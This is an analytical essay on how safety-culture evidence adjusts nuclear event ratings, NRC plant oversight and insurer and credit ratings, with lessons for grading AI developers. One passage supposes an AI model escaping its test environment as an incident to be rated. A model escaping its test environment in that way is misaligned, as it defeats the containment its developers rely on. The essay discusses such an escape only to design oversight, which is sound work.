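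All three events have the same published level, although one was a set of skipped tests and another left a safety system unavailable for 18 days. National officers exchange a form that explains each rating, but the information for the public omits the explanation. Publishing the base grade and the adjustment separately would show the public how each level was reached and take almost no extra work.

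### No reduction for a good culture

The rule can raise an event's level for a poor safety culture but cannot lower it for an excellent one. The IAEA considers culture relevant because a poor one may lead staff to act in ways that the plant's designers did not assume. This suggests that the base grade already assumes staff will do their jobs properly, so lowering it because they did would count their good conduct twice.

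Raters can still lower a rating based on judgements about likelihood. If equipment was out of order for only a couple of hours and staff normally test it monthly, raters should consider reducing the base grade. For a defect or leak that might have become something worse but did not, they first rate the event as if the worse outcome had happened, then lower the level according to how likely that outcome was.

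In Example 28, a reactor leaked 22 tonnes of coolant, about a tenth of its total, during refuelling. An uncontrolled leak would have been Level 1. The raters lowered the rating to 0 because the operators were unlikely to lose control of the leak. They then raised it back to 1 because the plant's checks had not covered a safety interlock that failed, and this deficiency was known before the leak.

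Confidence in the operators therefore helped the plant in this case, though by affecting the estimate of likelihood, not as a reward for good culture. The distinction is useful, but a rater who thinks highly of a plant's staff might make a generous estimate. A company rating that forbids upward adjustments could have the same weakness if its base grade includes an estimate of how well employees would handle an emergency.

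### The current edition and the scale's inconsistencies

These rules come from the 2008 edition of the manual. A revision has been in preparation for years. In April 2018, more than 70 participants from 51 countries and two international organisations met to review a draft that took account of the Fukushima accident (IAEA, 2018). The chair expected the revision to bring "greater consistency" to the use of the scale. But the NRC still told staff to use the 2008 edition when it reissued its directive in January 2026.

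Independent researchers have found serious inconsistencies between INES levels and the costs of accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 nuclear accidents and incidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, including property damage, evacuation, clean-up and loss of life. Only 72 had an INES level. They found that, given its cost, Fukushima would have needed a level between 10 and 11 to be consistent with the others, above the scale's maximum of 7.

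This comparison is only partly fair. INES is not meant to measure financial cost, and an accident near a city may cost far more than one that releases the same amount of radiation in a remote area. The scale also stops at 7, so it cannot distinguish among the worst accidents. But Wheatley and colleagues also found the levels inconsistent with a measure based on the amount of radiation released. This criticism is stronger because the size of the release is one of the scale's own criteria for Levels 4 to 7.

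They add that the IAEA both promotes and regulates nuclear energy, so nobody should take the objectivity of its data for granted. However, countries decide whether and how to rate their own events, so the more immediate risk is that a government or an operator benefits from a low rating.

The study provides little evidence about how consistently raters apply the adjustment for safety culture, because its comparisons concern damage and radiation, while the adjustment applies to events that caused no such harm. Measuring that consistency would require several teams to rate the same events independently.

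### Copying the rule into a rating of companies

The IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety performance of companies. Its reasons are that there are few serious events, that countries have different arrangements for reporting minor ones, and that raters have difficulty being precise at the boundary between Levels 0 and 1. The last two reasons are directly relevant to anyone who wants to adapt the rule, since a judgement about culture changed the rating at that boundary in Example 33. The IAEA's *The INES Scale* adds that some countries do not apply the scale's full scope. It also advises against rating old events again with the latest rules, because the method has changed over the years.

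A grader should therefore not add up or average the levels of a company's events, because that would reward companies for hiding them. The operator of Japan's Shika plant hid a 1999 accident until 2007, according to The Japan Times, and the event later got a Level 2 rating. Until the accident came to light, hiding it made the company's public record look better. An AI developer that reports every near miss could likewise appear more dangerous than a competitor that reports none.

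A company rating could borrow the rules of this adjustment without going against the warning. It could let culture move the grade in only one direction, set a single limit for several related problems, and forbid counting the same problem twice. Birch, the hypothetical developer that silences its staff, would then drop by one letter, and no further even if an auditor also found poor procedures.

The nuclear scale provides no evidence that one step is the right limit for a company's grade. One INES level nominally represents a tenfold difference in an event's severity, but a step between letter grades for risk management has no fixed size. The step from B to C might be much larger on one grading scale than on another, so the grader would need a separate argument for the size of the limit.

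The rule also relies on operating limits that make many violations easy to identify. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is its safety framework, which the company writes itself. A developer with strict commitments could therefore lose a grade for conduct that would not break another developer's vaguer ones. A grader who copied the nuclear rule would need a common list of required practices, so that companies could not avoid an adjustment by promising less.

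An INES rating can stay the same once it is final because it describes a single event, but a company's culture can improve or deteriorate. A grader who lowers Birch's grade therefore has to decide what would restore it, such as a clean audit, a fixed period without retaliation, or both. Without such a rule, the adjustment would either become permanent or end whenever the grader stopped paying attention to it.

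Rating incidents at AI developers instead of the developers themselves would follow the nuclear scale more closely. If a model escaped a test environment, raters could set a base grade from what the model did and which safeguards still worked, then add a level if staff had ignored an earlier warning. This would tie the evidence about culture to a specific failure. But a developer with a terrible culture and no known incidents would get no rating, so companies would still need a separate grade.

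## US nuclear plant oversight: culture problems trigger scrutiny

The NRC grades every operating nuclear plant in the United States through its Reactor Oversight Process. Under its rules, evidence of a poor safety culture cannot lower a plant's grade, but it leads to warnings, follow-up inspections and eventually a request that the company have its culture assessed. Similar evidence can add a level to an event's rating on the international scale.

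### From findings to a column

The process began in 2000 and covers seven areas, including emergency preparedness and the systems that limit damage after a fault. Every quarter, companies report performance indicators such as failures of safety equipment, and NRC inspectors examine what the indicators don't cover. An inspector who discovers a deficiency, such as staff not following a procedure, records it as a finding. Every indicator and finding has a colour that shows its significance: Green for very low, White for low, Yellow for moderate and Red for high.

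The colours determine a plant's column in the Action Matrix, a table in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

| Column | Results that put a plant there | NRC response beyond routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, apart from any White findings the company identified itself | None |
| 2 | Any other White results | An inspection of how the company dealt with the causes |
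| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection, including whether culture contributed |
| 4 | Several Yellows or one Red | An in-depth inspection, written commitments from the company and possible orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | An order to shut down |

A plant's column is its base grade. Good results don't offset bad ones, so a single Red finding puts a plant in Column 4 even if everything else is Green. Minor failures don't add up either, so a plant with forty Green findings stays in Column 1.

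Column 5 depends more on judgement, because the NRC has to conclude that it lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public. One example the NRC gives is a pattern of managers failing to stop significant problems from recurring, which comes close to a judgement about culture. But the NRC generally expects a plant to go through Column 4 first, so it would be unlikely to use Column 5 for a plant with a bad culture and no serious findings.

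Very few plants are near that point. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of 95 reactors in the top category for 2025 and the other five in the second.

### How safety culture enters

Inspectors can tag a finding with one of three contributing causes, which the NRC calls cross-cutting areas. "Human performance" covers how people carry out their work, so it would apply if a mechanic repaired a valve without an approved work order. "Problem identification and resolution" covers how well the company finds and fixes its own faults. "Safety-conscious work environment" covers whether employees feel free to raise concerns.

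Twice a year, NRC staff count the tags from the previous 12 months. A plant has a "theme" if at least 20 findings are tagged with human performance, or at least 12 with problem identification and resolution. For the work environment, one finding is enough if the problem affected more than one person. A plant also has a work environment theme if it receives a serious enforcement action over discrimination or a chilling effect letter, in which the NRC warns a company that its employees may be afraid to speak up. Staff look back over 18 months for these.

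The lower threshold for the work environment makes sense because a single case of intimidation can stop a whole department from raising concerns, whereas one more breach of procedure adds little to a list of nineteen.

A theme becomes a "cross-cutting issue" if it appears in three consecutive assessments, or four if it concerns the work environment. If it is still there in the next letter, the NRC may ask the company to explain itself at a public meeting and to get an independent assessment of its safety culture. Assessors count as independent even if they come from the company's head office or another of its plants, provided they have no responsibility for what they are assessing. The NRC expects a third-party assessment, by people from outside the company, only for plants in Columns 4 and 5.

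None of these steps changes the plant's column. The NRC can make its response stricter or more lenient than the matrix prescribes if a regional office requests it, the director of the NRC's reactor office agrees, and the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official, approves it and informs the commissioners. According to the manual, such a departure should not be used to change the column, so the adjustment limit for culture is zero.

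Even proven discrimination against an employee changes the column only if it involves a finding with its own colour. The NRC handles the discrimination itself through a separate enforcement process.

Culture can still affect how long a plant stays in a bad column. To leave Column 4, a company has to fulfil the commitments it made to the NRC, which could include changes to its culture. To leave Column 3, it has to meet the objectives of an inspection that covers whether culture contributed to the failure.

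### One plant through the rules

Suppose that staff at an invented plant, Cedar, make many small mistakes in their work, all of them Green:

| NRC letter | Human performance findings, previous 12 months | Culture status | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 2 | 22 | Theme | 1 |
| September, year 2 | 21 | Theme, second time | 1 |
| March, year 3 | 24 | Cross-cutting issue | 1 |
| September, year 3 | 20 | Issue continues, and the NRC may request a culture assessment | 1 |

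The request could come 32 months after the first of these mistakes, and Cedar would have been in the top column the whole time.

In October, inspectors discover that a backup pump has been unreliable, and the NRC rates the finding White, which moves Cedar to Column 2. Cedar would have stayed in Column 1 if its own engineers had identified the problem first. A second White finding, on a different system, does not change its column.

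Then a serious equipment failure leads to a Yellow finding and turns a performance indicator Yellow. Two Yellows would put Cedar in Column 4, but the NRC forbids double counting when a finding and an indicator have the same underlying cause. Its staff recalculate the indicator without the failure. If the result is Green, only the finding counts and Cedar goes to Column 3. If other failures keep the indicator Yellow, both count and Cedar goes to Column 4.

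The culture warnings had no effect on any of these moves. If Cedar had received a chilling effect letter, it would have had a theme immediately, but the NRC could have put off requesting a culture assessment for even longer:

18 months until the fourth letter + 12 months until the issue's third letter = 30 months

That is 30 months after the first letter about the theme, compared with 18 months for human performance. The NRC says this is because problems with the work environment take time to correct. This is a good reason not to expect a quick recovery, but it doesn't justify waiting so long to find out what is wrong.

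### Davis-Besse and the rules since

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. Corrosion of this kind develops slowly, so a company that routinely looks for problems and reports them has many chances to catch it. According to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, the discovery led the agency to strengthen its ability to detect a weak safety culture, and the new rules took effect in 2006.

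The NRC issued a policy statement on employees who raise concerns in 1996, after retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone plant, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*. But in 2004 the commissioners decided against adding a routine inspection of safety culture and used the system of tags instead.

The trigger for scrutiny has become less sensitive over time. Under the NRC's manual (2007), four findings with the same specific cause made a theme. In 2015, the NRC raised the number to six and required a theme to last for three consecutive assessments before it became a cross-cutting issue. It also introduced themes for a whole area. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), staff counted 18 occasions since 2015 when a plant crossed a theme threshold. The original threshold of four would have produced 89. Only two themes became cross-cutting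 issues, one about the work environment and one about human performance.

NRC staff concluded that companies were correcting these problems without the NRC having to declare an issue. This is plausible, because half of the 89 themes would have lasted for only one assessment. But some inspectors said the thresholds were too high, which would also explain why the NRC declared few issues.

Pressure for further changes came from the 2024 ADVANCE Act and a May 2025 presidential order, which told the NRC to revise the process and reduce unnecessary burdens. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved the staff's main proposals, and the revised manual followed in May 2026.

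Inspectors now tag a finding with one of the three areas. Previously they had to pick one of 23 specific causes, and several could fit the same mistake. The simpler choice should reduce disputes, but companies will learn less about what to fix.

A plant can also now have any number of White results and stay in Column 2. Previously, three in the same broad performance area put a plant in Column 3, where inspectors check whether culture contributed. Staff acknowledged the loss of that check in these cases and suggested that a separate inspection of the work environment could compensate. The change will probably affect few plants, as none had reached Column 3 this way since 2015.

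The new treatment excludes White findings that a company identifies itself, so conduct associated with a good culture can protect a plant's grade. The NRC already made a similar exception for old design faults that companies discover through voluntary reviews. Staff estimate that companies identified about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024. Excluding these findings is sensible, since otherwise a company that looked hard for faults could end up in a worse column than one that didn't look. But staff also warned that the exclusion could mask declining performance. It's also odd that reporting a fault can keep a plant in Column 1 when intimidating the people who report faults can't move it out.

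In March 2026, the commissioners also voted for a leaner inspection programme. The NRC says this and other changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38% (*Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). NRC Chairman Ho Nieh justified the changes by citing the industry's high level of safety (Nuclear News, *NRC adopts ROP updates*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the changes to take effect in the next inspection cycle (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026).

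The NRC expects fewer Green findings as a result, Nuclear News adds. Tags come from findings, so there will be fewer of those too. If findings fell by the same 38% as inspection hours, a plant would need problems that used to produce about 32 tagged findings to reach the threshold today:

20 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 32

The actual fall could be smaller or larger, because the NRC also changed the test for recording a minor problem as a finding. In January, the commissioners told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds for themes or propose another objective method. The May manual has thresholds of 20 and 12. Unless the NRC lowers them as findings decline, the system will become even less sensitive.

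### Does a poor culture predict trouble?

The most comprehensive survey of American plants supports a link between safety culture and performance. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) analysed 2,876 responses, about 46 per site, from 63 sites that included 97% of the country's nuclear plants. They compared each site's average answers with eleven measures of performance, both for the period of the survey and for a year later. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, allegations to the NRC, human errors, injuries and the plant's column.

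Based on earlier research, Morrow and colleagues expected correlations of 0.20 to 0.30 in size, with better culture scores going together with fewer problems. They reported statistically significant relationships with several of the measures. Correlations in the expected range are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common:

0.20² = 4%

0.30² = 9%

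The number of plants also limits what such a study can detect. With 63 sites, a correlation has to be at least about 0.25 to be significant in the usual two-sided test, so a real but weaker relationship could easily be missed. False positives are also likely, because with eleven measures at two points in time, about one of the 22 comparisons would be significant by chance.

A cross-sectional comparison, which measures everything at the same time, can't show what caused what. Employees may rate their plant's culture poorly because the plant keeps shutting down. Ageing equipment or a tight budget could harm both culture and performance. Checking performance a year later helps establish the order of events, but a plant that was already doing badly may have continued to do so. Researchers would have to follow the same plants for years and see whether changes in culture came before changes in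 performance.

Some of the outcomes also depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who might look harder at a plant where the staff seem unhappy.

Evidence from other workplaces is somewhat stronger. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses published between 2006 and 2010, each pooling the results of many studies. Safety culture correlated with accidents or injuries at −0.22 to −0.39, so it may account for 5 to 15% of the variation in them. The correlations with safe behaviour were larger, from 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported their own behaviour. Someone who thinks well of her employer might rate both the culture and her own conduct generously.

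Studies that followed organisations over time had mixed results. One covered only 13 offshore oil and gas installations, too few to establish much. In another, which lasted five years, employees' behaviour predicted accidents in the following year but their perceptions of safety did not. Much of this research is about injuries to workers, and a company that is good at preventing falls and burns could still neglect the safety of its reactor.

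In a review published in 2023, NRC staff found that plants with themes were at least twice as likely as plants without them to leave Column 1 within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have a precursor event in that time. A precursor event is one that could have led to reactor core damage. This finding is more relevant to the grade than a survey because it tests the warning signs that the NRC uses.

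It doesn't establish that culture was the reason, however. Themes, except those about the work environment, require many findings, and a plant with many findings may be more likely to decline whatever caused them. A better test would compare plants with the same number of findings but different tags.

### Should the warnings count?

The size of this effect is a good reason not to let culture problems change a plant's column. Suppose 5% of plants without a theme leave Column 1 in a given year. If a theme doubles the risk, 90% of plants with one will still stay. Lowering the grade of every plant with a theme would therefore mostly affect plants that weren't about to decline, and an unneeded inspection would do them much less harm than an undeserved lower grade.

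Attaching a penalty to the tags could also make them less reliable. NRC staff reported that as a plant approached a threshold, inspectors and companies put more work into choosing the right tag. They would probably argue much harder if the tag could move the plant to a worse column. An early NRC review of research on safety culture concluded that the field still needed to identify reliable performance indicators. The evidence has improved since then, but deciding why a mechanic skipped a step still takes judgement.

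Counting the tags would also involve some double counting, because each tagged finding already has a colour. The event scale avoids this by excluding facts that affected the base grade. A similar exclusion would be harder to apply to themes in human performance or problem identification, which consist entirely of findings already assessed under the matrix. But Green findings never add up in the matrix, so a long series of them is information that the plant's column leaves out.

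Critics say the NRC lets known warnings go without consequences. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, Lochbaum (2014) complained that the NRC calls a positive safety culture important but doesn't require companies to have one. He wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long monitored nuclear safety. Slides from the National Academies on the NRC's approach support the factual part of his complaint. They describe safety culture as an expectation, not a regulatory requirement, which the NRC assesses mainly after an event or a decline in performance.

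This timing is the system's main weakness. The NRC started tracking culture to notice problems early, but it saves its most thorough assessment for plants in Columns 4 and 5. The NRC's 2023 review concluded that the tagging programme had not fully met its objectives. The reviewers proposed adding a periodic culture assessment, which NRC staff estimated would take 60 to 80 inspection hours, a small addition to the thousands of hours the NRC spends on each reactor. NRC managers suggested discussing culture concerns with companies during regular reviews, and the office in charge of the programme supported this. Since 2024, the NRC has instructed managers in its manual to consider raising a concern with a company if similar tags keep increasing for more than one quarter.

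Keeping culture out of the column is defensible because the column records how a plant has performed, and themes only weakly predict how it will perform. The NRC's slow, optional follow-up is much harder to justify. The NRC could keep the column as it is, publish the culture status next to it, and request an assessment as soon as a work environment theme appears. Readers would then see that Cedar differed from a plant with a clean record.

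This approach suits a regulator that keeps at least two inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. A non-profit grading AI developers has no such powers, so it would need either to get a developer to agree to an inspection in advance or to have a rule that it will report any refusal beside the grade.

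## Insurer and credit ratings: published limits, and what happened without them

AM Best, an American agency that rates insurance companies, lets evidence about risk management change an insurer's grade only within a published range. Very weak risk management can lower the grade by up to four steps, while excellent risk management can raise it by only one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts at a leading credit rating agency often made adjustments beyond their main model when grading complex debt securities. The securities that benefited most from these adjustments later had the most severe downgrades.

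### The starting grade

AM Best's long-term credit rating is an opinion on whether an insurer can meet its financial obligations. The scale starts at aaa and runs down through aa, a, bbb and so on, and most levels have plus and minus versions. Each step, such as the one from a to a-, is a notch.

The base grade comes from balance sheet strength, which is mainly about whether the company has enough capital to absorb heavy losses. AM Best measures this with a ratio:

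(available capital − required capital) ÷ available capital × 100

An insurer needs more capital to survive a worse year. Gillard (2017), in *Best's Credit Rating Methodology & Stochastic Based BCAR*, explains that AM Best calculates an insurer's capital ratio at several levels of severity. The most severe level that counts towards balance sheet strength is a loss expected once in 250 years. An insurer with $100 million of capital that would need $81.5 million to survive that loss has a ratio of 18.5, which AM Best calls "very strong". A ratio above 25 would be "strongest".

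Analysts start with the ratio, but they also consider the quality of the insurer's assets, reserves and reinsurance (insurance it buys for itself). They then look up the base grade in a table that accounts for the country where the insurer operates. In the most stable countries, the strongest balance sheet gets an a+ or an a, and a very strong one gets an a or an a-. In the riskiest countries, even the strongest gets no more than a bbb+. Since each cell in the upper part of the table contains two or three grades, analysts have a notch or two of discretion before they make any adjustment.

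### How far the adjustments can go

AM Best then adjusts the base grade for three aspects of the business, and finally for anything exceptional:

| Adjustment | Most it can add | Most it can subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Operating performance: how profitable and stable the business is | 2 notches | 3 notches |
| Business profile: market position, products, quality of management | 2 | 2 |
| Enterprise risk management: how the company identifies and controls its risks | 1 | 4 |
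| Comprehensive adjustment: anything that sets the company far apart from its peers | 1 | 1 |

These ranges have been stable. *Political Risk and Emerging Markets and Its Implications on Insurance Ratings* (Modica and Herman, 2019) gave the same figures as *Open Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Risk-Sharing Mechanisms* (Holzberger and Lagomarsino, 2024). AM Best revised its methodology in January 2024 without changing the core components, and in 2026 it was using the August 2024 edition.

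Holzberger and Lagomarsino's diagram also includes the note "Maximum + 2", which probably means the first three adjustments together can raise a grade by at most two notches. If so, an insurer could gain at most three notches and could in theory lose ten, counting the comprehensive adjustment.

The range for risk management is the most lopsided of the four. Gillard's presentation describes what each level requires:

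| Level | Notches | Description in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | +1 | A sophisticated system, tested over time and under stress, that reaches the whole company |
| Appropriate | 0 | A system that is well developed, or adequate for the company's size and complexity |
| Marginal | −1 | A developing system, with key elements missing or already proven inadequate |
| Weak | −2 | Management is still exploring formal procedures, and capabilities are insufficient |
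| Very weak | −3 or −4 | Little evidence of a formal system, and severe deficiencies |

AM Best judges all of this relative to the insurer's own risks. A small company selling simple policies can be rated "appropriate" with a system that would be inadequate for a global group. The same principle would suit AI developers. A company whose models could do more damage should need better controls to earn the same grade.

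The five descriptions don't mention culture, which analysts consider one stage earlier, when they examine five parts of the insurer's system: "governance and risk culture", risk identification, risk appetite (how much risk the company has decided to accept), stress testing and controls. According to *The Critical Function of Stress Testing* (Burtone, McGuigan and Mount, 2024), AM Best places each part on a scale from "embedded" to "unrecognized". A poor culture can therefore contribute to a fall of up to four notches, but these presentations give no formula for converting the five parts into a level. An AM Best committee decides the rating after a continuing dialogue with the insurer's management.

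Rating agencies' public explanations of their assessments are often about formal arrangements. In a release on Columbia Mutual, a regional American insurer, AM Best justified an "appropriate" assessment by citing the company's formal statements of risk appetite and its reinsurance programme. An insurer could have both and still have employees who hide bad news.

The four-notch limit is also less strict than it looks, because evidence about governance can affect the other components. Manyem (2023), in *NCOIL Special Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Series*, lists audit problems under balance sheet strength, losses from fraud and fines under operating performance, and inexperienced board members under business profile. A board that isn't involved in risk management counts against the risk management score. Manyem says a single factor may affect more than one component if it is material.

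Some of this overlap is legitimate. A large fine reduces an insurer's earnings and may also be evidence that its controls failed, which is a separate concern. But under the international nuclear event scale, raters may not count a fact again once it has affected the base grade, and Manyem describes no such rule. A committee that marked an insurer down for poor managers under business profile could easily mark it down for them again under risk management.

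### W. R. Berkley, step by step

AM Best (2026) raised the rating of the Mexican insurer Berkley International Seguros México from aa- to aa. The company depends on reinsurance and capital from its American parent group, W. R. Berkley, so its rating largely follows the group's. AM Best rated the group's balance sheet "strongest", its operating performance "strong", its business profile "favourable" and its risk management "appropriate".

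The release doesn't set out the calculation, but the published ranges reproduce the result if the group starts from the higher of the two base grades for the strongest balance sheets:

a+ + 1 (operating performance) + 1 (business profile) + 0 (risk management) = aa

The upgrade also fits. AM Best attributed it to improvements in the group's balance sheet, and moving from the lower base grade to the higher one would raise the rating from aa- to aa.

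Now suppose only the assessment of risk management had been different:

| Risk management | Total adjustment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | +3, reduced to +2 by the maximum | aa |
| Appropriate | +2 | aa |
| Marginal | +1 | aa- |
| Weak | 0 | a+ |
| Very weak | −1 or −2 | a or a- |

Better risk management would not raise the group's rating, because its profits and market position have already brought it to the maximum. This is consistent with Manyem's remark that good governance might not affect a rating at all. An a- is still in the band that AM Best labels "Excellent", so an insurer with severe deficiencies in risk management could in theory keep that label, although a company run so badly would probably not earn high marks for its performance and business profile for long.

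AM Best says a further upgrade is possible, though unlikely, if the group's operating performance rises to "very strong". That doesn't quite fit if the maximum covers the first three adjustments, because the improvement alone would then add nothing. Either an upgrade would need the comprehensive adjustment, or the maximum should be read differently. ICMIF, a federation of cooperative and mutual insurers, reports that AM Best doesn't commonly use the comprehensive adjustment.

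AM Best rarely imposes the penalty for poor risk management either. According to *Increased Economic Risks Highlight Importance of ERM Programs*, a report on an AM Best commentary, more than 90% of the insurers AM Best rates have risk management it considers "appropriate" or better. Fewer than one in ten therefore loses a notch or more, although AM Best also found that many insurers lack robust stress tests. The percentage alone doesn't show why so few are penalised. The industry may be well managed, badly run insurers may not seek a rating, or AM Best may be lenient because insurers pay for their ratings.

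It still makes sense to let analysts mark an insurer down for bad risk management by more than they can mark it up for good, because bad risk management may not show up until a disaster, while good risk management should eventually show up in profits and capital, which AM Best already counts. A small maximum reward also limits how much a company can gain by impressing the committee.

Copying the range to another scale requires checking the units first. AM Best's largest penalty for risk management is four notches, which is slightly more than one letter because each whole letter on its scale is three notches. On a scale with five letters and no plus or minus, a four-step penalty would take a company from the top to the bottom. AM Best's limit is therefore closer to a fall from B to C for Birch, the invented developer that silences its staff, than to a fall from A to E.

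### S&P's adjustments and its liquidity ceiling

S&P Global Ratings, one of the largest credit rating agencies, also separates the base grade from the adjustments. For an ordinary company, the agency's analysts assess the business (how risky its industry and competitive position are) and its finances, then combine the two into a starting grade called the anchor. Under the *Corporate Methodology* (2013), five factors can then modify the anchor: diversification, capital structure, financial policy, liquidity, and management and governance. The 2024 edition keeps the same five.

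Each factor can raise or lower the anchor by one or more notches, or leave it unchanged. Analysts judge which description fits the factor, and that description determines the number of notches. S&P Global Ratings' *Methodology* (2024) defines management and governance as how owners, directors and executives oversee and direct the company. This is narrower than safety culture, since it concerns the people at the top and the risk to lenders.

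S&P also uses adjustments that can lower a rating but not raise it. One table in S&P Global Ratings' *How We Rate Insurers* (2019) has three levels: neutral, which changes nothing; moderately negative, which subtracts one notch; and negative, which subtracts two or more.

Weak liquidity has a different effect. Liquidity is a company's ability to pay what it owes in the near future, and S&P Global Ratings' *Methodology And Assumptions* (2019) compares the cash a company can draw on with the cash it will need. A company with $900 million available and $1 billion to pay has a ratio of 0.9 and a shortfall of $100 million. Under the criteria S&P adopted in 2013, a company with "less than adequate" liquidity can get no more than a bb+ on its own strength, and one with "weak" liquidity no more than a b-. For a company that would otherwise get an a-:

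min(a-, bb+) = bb+, a loss of four notches

The ceiling makes sense because a profitable business with excellent products can still default if it runs out of cash. A cash shortage also suits a ceiling because analysts can identify it largely from figures.

As a last step, analysts compare the company with others that have similar ratings. Under the 2013 criteria, this comparison can raise or lower the result by one notch. AM Best's comprehensive adjustment has the same range. Both agencies allow a little discretion at the end, when analysts have seen everything, but not enough to override the rest of the method.

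### How analysts enlarged the AAA slices

The debt securities that analysts graded generously were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank or fund manager pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the income in slices called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the top one last, so the top tranche can get an AAA, the highest rating, even if many of the loans are risky. Investors accept a lower return on AAA debt, so a larger AAA tranche reduces what the seller has to pay out on the whole deal.

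A rating agency's model estimates how many of the loans could default in a very bad scenario, which determines how large the AAA tranche can safely be. Suppose the model allows 70% of a $500 million pool and the analysts approve 78%:

0.70 × 500 = $350 million

0.78 × 500 = $390 million

The adjustment gives an AAA to $40 million of debt that the model would have rated lower. An agency that limited adjustments to a certain number of notches could miss this, because the top tranche keeps the same grade and only grows in size.

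Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, measured these adjustments for 916 CDOs. They compared the size of the AAA tranche that the agency's own model implied with the size the agency approved. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers deals issued from January 1997 to December 2007, they report that the actual AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied.

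There could have been good reasons for this, since a model might not account for a skilled manager or extra investor protection that would justify a larger tranche. Griffin and Tang tested the likely explanations and found that they accounted for little of the difference. However, they found a clear tendency for analysts to add more when the model allowed a smaller AAA tranche.

Deals with larger upward adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments weren't just correcting the model's random errors. Some upward correction would have been sensible, because an unusually low result is more likely than others to be too low. But if the analysts had only been correcting such errors, the heavily adjusted deals should have done about as well as other AAA deals. In an earlier version of their paper, Griffin and Tang conclude that the model's direct results were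 more accurate than the ratings the agency assigned.

Many of the heavily adjusted deals probably held riskier loans, which would have done badly under any rating. That doesn't justify the adjustments, because the model's limit on AAA debt was already lower for these deals, and the analysts reversed part of that reduction. The use of downgrades as evidence is a stronger objection. Downgrades are the agency's own decisions, and these were made during an extraordinary crisis, so they are a less reliable measure of the original ratings' quality than actual losses would be.

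The study also doesn't show that the model was good, because a model that was far too optimistic could still have been more accurate than the adjusted ratings.

### What the payments explain

The company selling a CDO pays the agency for its rating and can usually choose which agencies to hire. It wants a large AAA tranche, and an agency that refuses may lose the next deal. Griffin and Tang's results are what one would expect if analysts gave in to this pressure. The adjustments favoured the seller and were largest where the model was least favourable.

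But their comparison can't prove that the fees were the cause, because it has no group of similar deals rated by an agency that investors paid. Analysts may also have shared the general optimism about housing and credit. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of the same market, provides more direct evidence about competition. It compares two ways in which fees could distort ratings. In rating shopping, the seller asks several agencies and uses the most lenient. In rating catering, an agency loosens its judgement to keep the business.

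AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one rating. Pure shopping should have produced the opposite result, since the seller of a deal with a single rating may have hidden a worse opinion. Investors seem to have seen single ratings as a warning sign, because they paid more for deals with two. The two agencies also disagreed considerably about how likely the loans were to default together, and even about the quality of the loans, but the AAA tranches they approved were typically the same size. Each agency adjusted its results upwards beyond its model when its competitor was making more lenient assumptions. This evidence fits catering much better than an honest attempt to add missing information.

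A published limit would have helped only partly. A 2% limit on what analysts could add to an AAA tranche would have ruled out adding 12%, and outsiders could have checked whether they kept to it. But an agency under the same pressure could still have loosened the assumptions inside the model, which a limit on adjustments wouldn't cover. AM Best's ranges have the same gap, because a committee that wanted to please an insurer could choose the higher base grade in the table, or call the insurer's risk management "appropriate" when it was "marginal".

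The record of CDO ratings is weak evidence about graders who take no money from the companies they grade. A non-profit that publishes a report card on AI developers has no fee to lose if it fails one of them. It may still be too harsh in order to attract attention to a campaign, or too generous in order to keep a company willing to answer its questions. A grader can also have a close relationship with a company without selling it a rating, as when SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The direction of any bias is much harder to predict than it was for CDOs.

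An asymmetric range like AM Best's protects well against flattery because it gives analysts little room to raise a grade, but a hostile grader can still lower one by up to four notches. If people suspect a campaigning organisation of being unfair to companies, the limit on lowering grades and the standard of proof for doing so matter more than the limit on raising them.

### The case for keeping analysts' judgement

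Models can only use the information put into them. A borrower's accounts may look fine even though its founder has just left, its largest customer is threatening to leave, or its managers are known for taking reckless bets. An analyst who talks to the company can learn these things and take them into account. Rating agencies have unusually good access to this kind of information. AM Best can use confidential business plans, projections and audit reports, although it doesn't audit the insurers or independently verify what they provide.

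S&P Global Ratings' *Top 10 Investor Questions On Our Ratings Process* (2020) says that over the previous 40 years, companies with higher ratings generally defaulted less often than companies with lower ones. Few graders can show results over such a long period, but this is S&P's own account. The ratings also combine calculation and judgement, so the same record would be possible if all the predictive value came from the calculations and the analysts' judgement made the ratings slightly worse.

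Bank lending offers a better test. In *The Role of Non-Financial Factors in Internal Credit Ratings*, Grunert, Norden and Weber (2005) studied credit files from four large German banks. They found that financial figures combined with non-financial factors, such as the quality of a borrower's management, predicted defaults more accurately than either alone. Judging management is fairly similar to judging a safety culture, so the finding gives some support for letting evidence about safety culture affect a developer's grade.

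The banks were also lending their own money, so a loan officer who rated a borrower too generously would cost the bank money if the borrower defaulted. When a rating agency approved an oversized AAA tranche, it collected its fee and investors bore the losses. This may explain why judgement helped at the banks and hurt at the agencies, though the two studies also differ in the borrowers, the period and the kind of debt.

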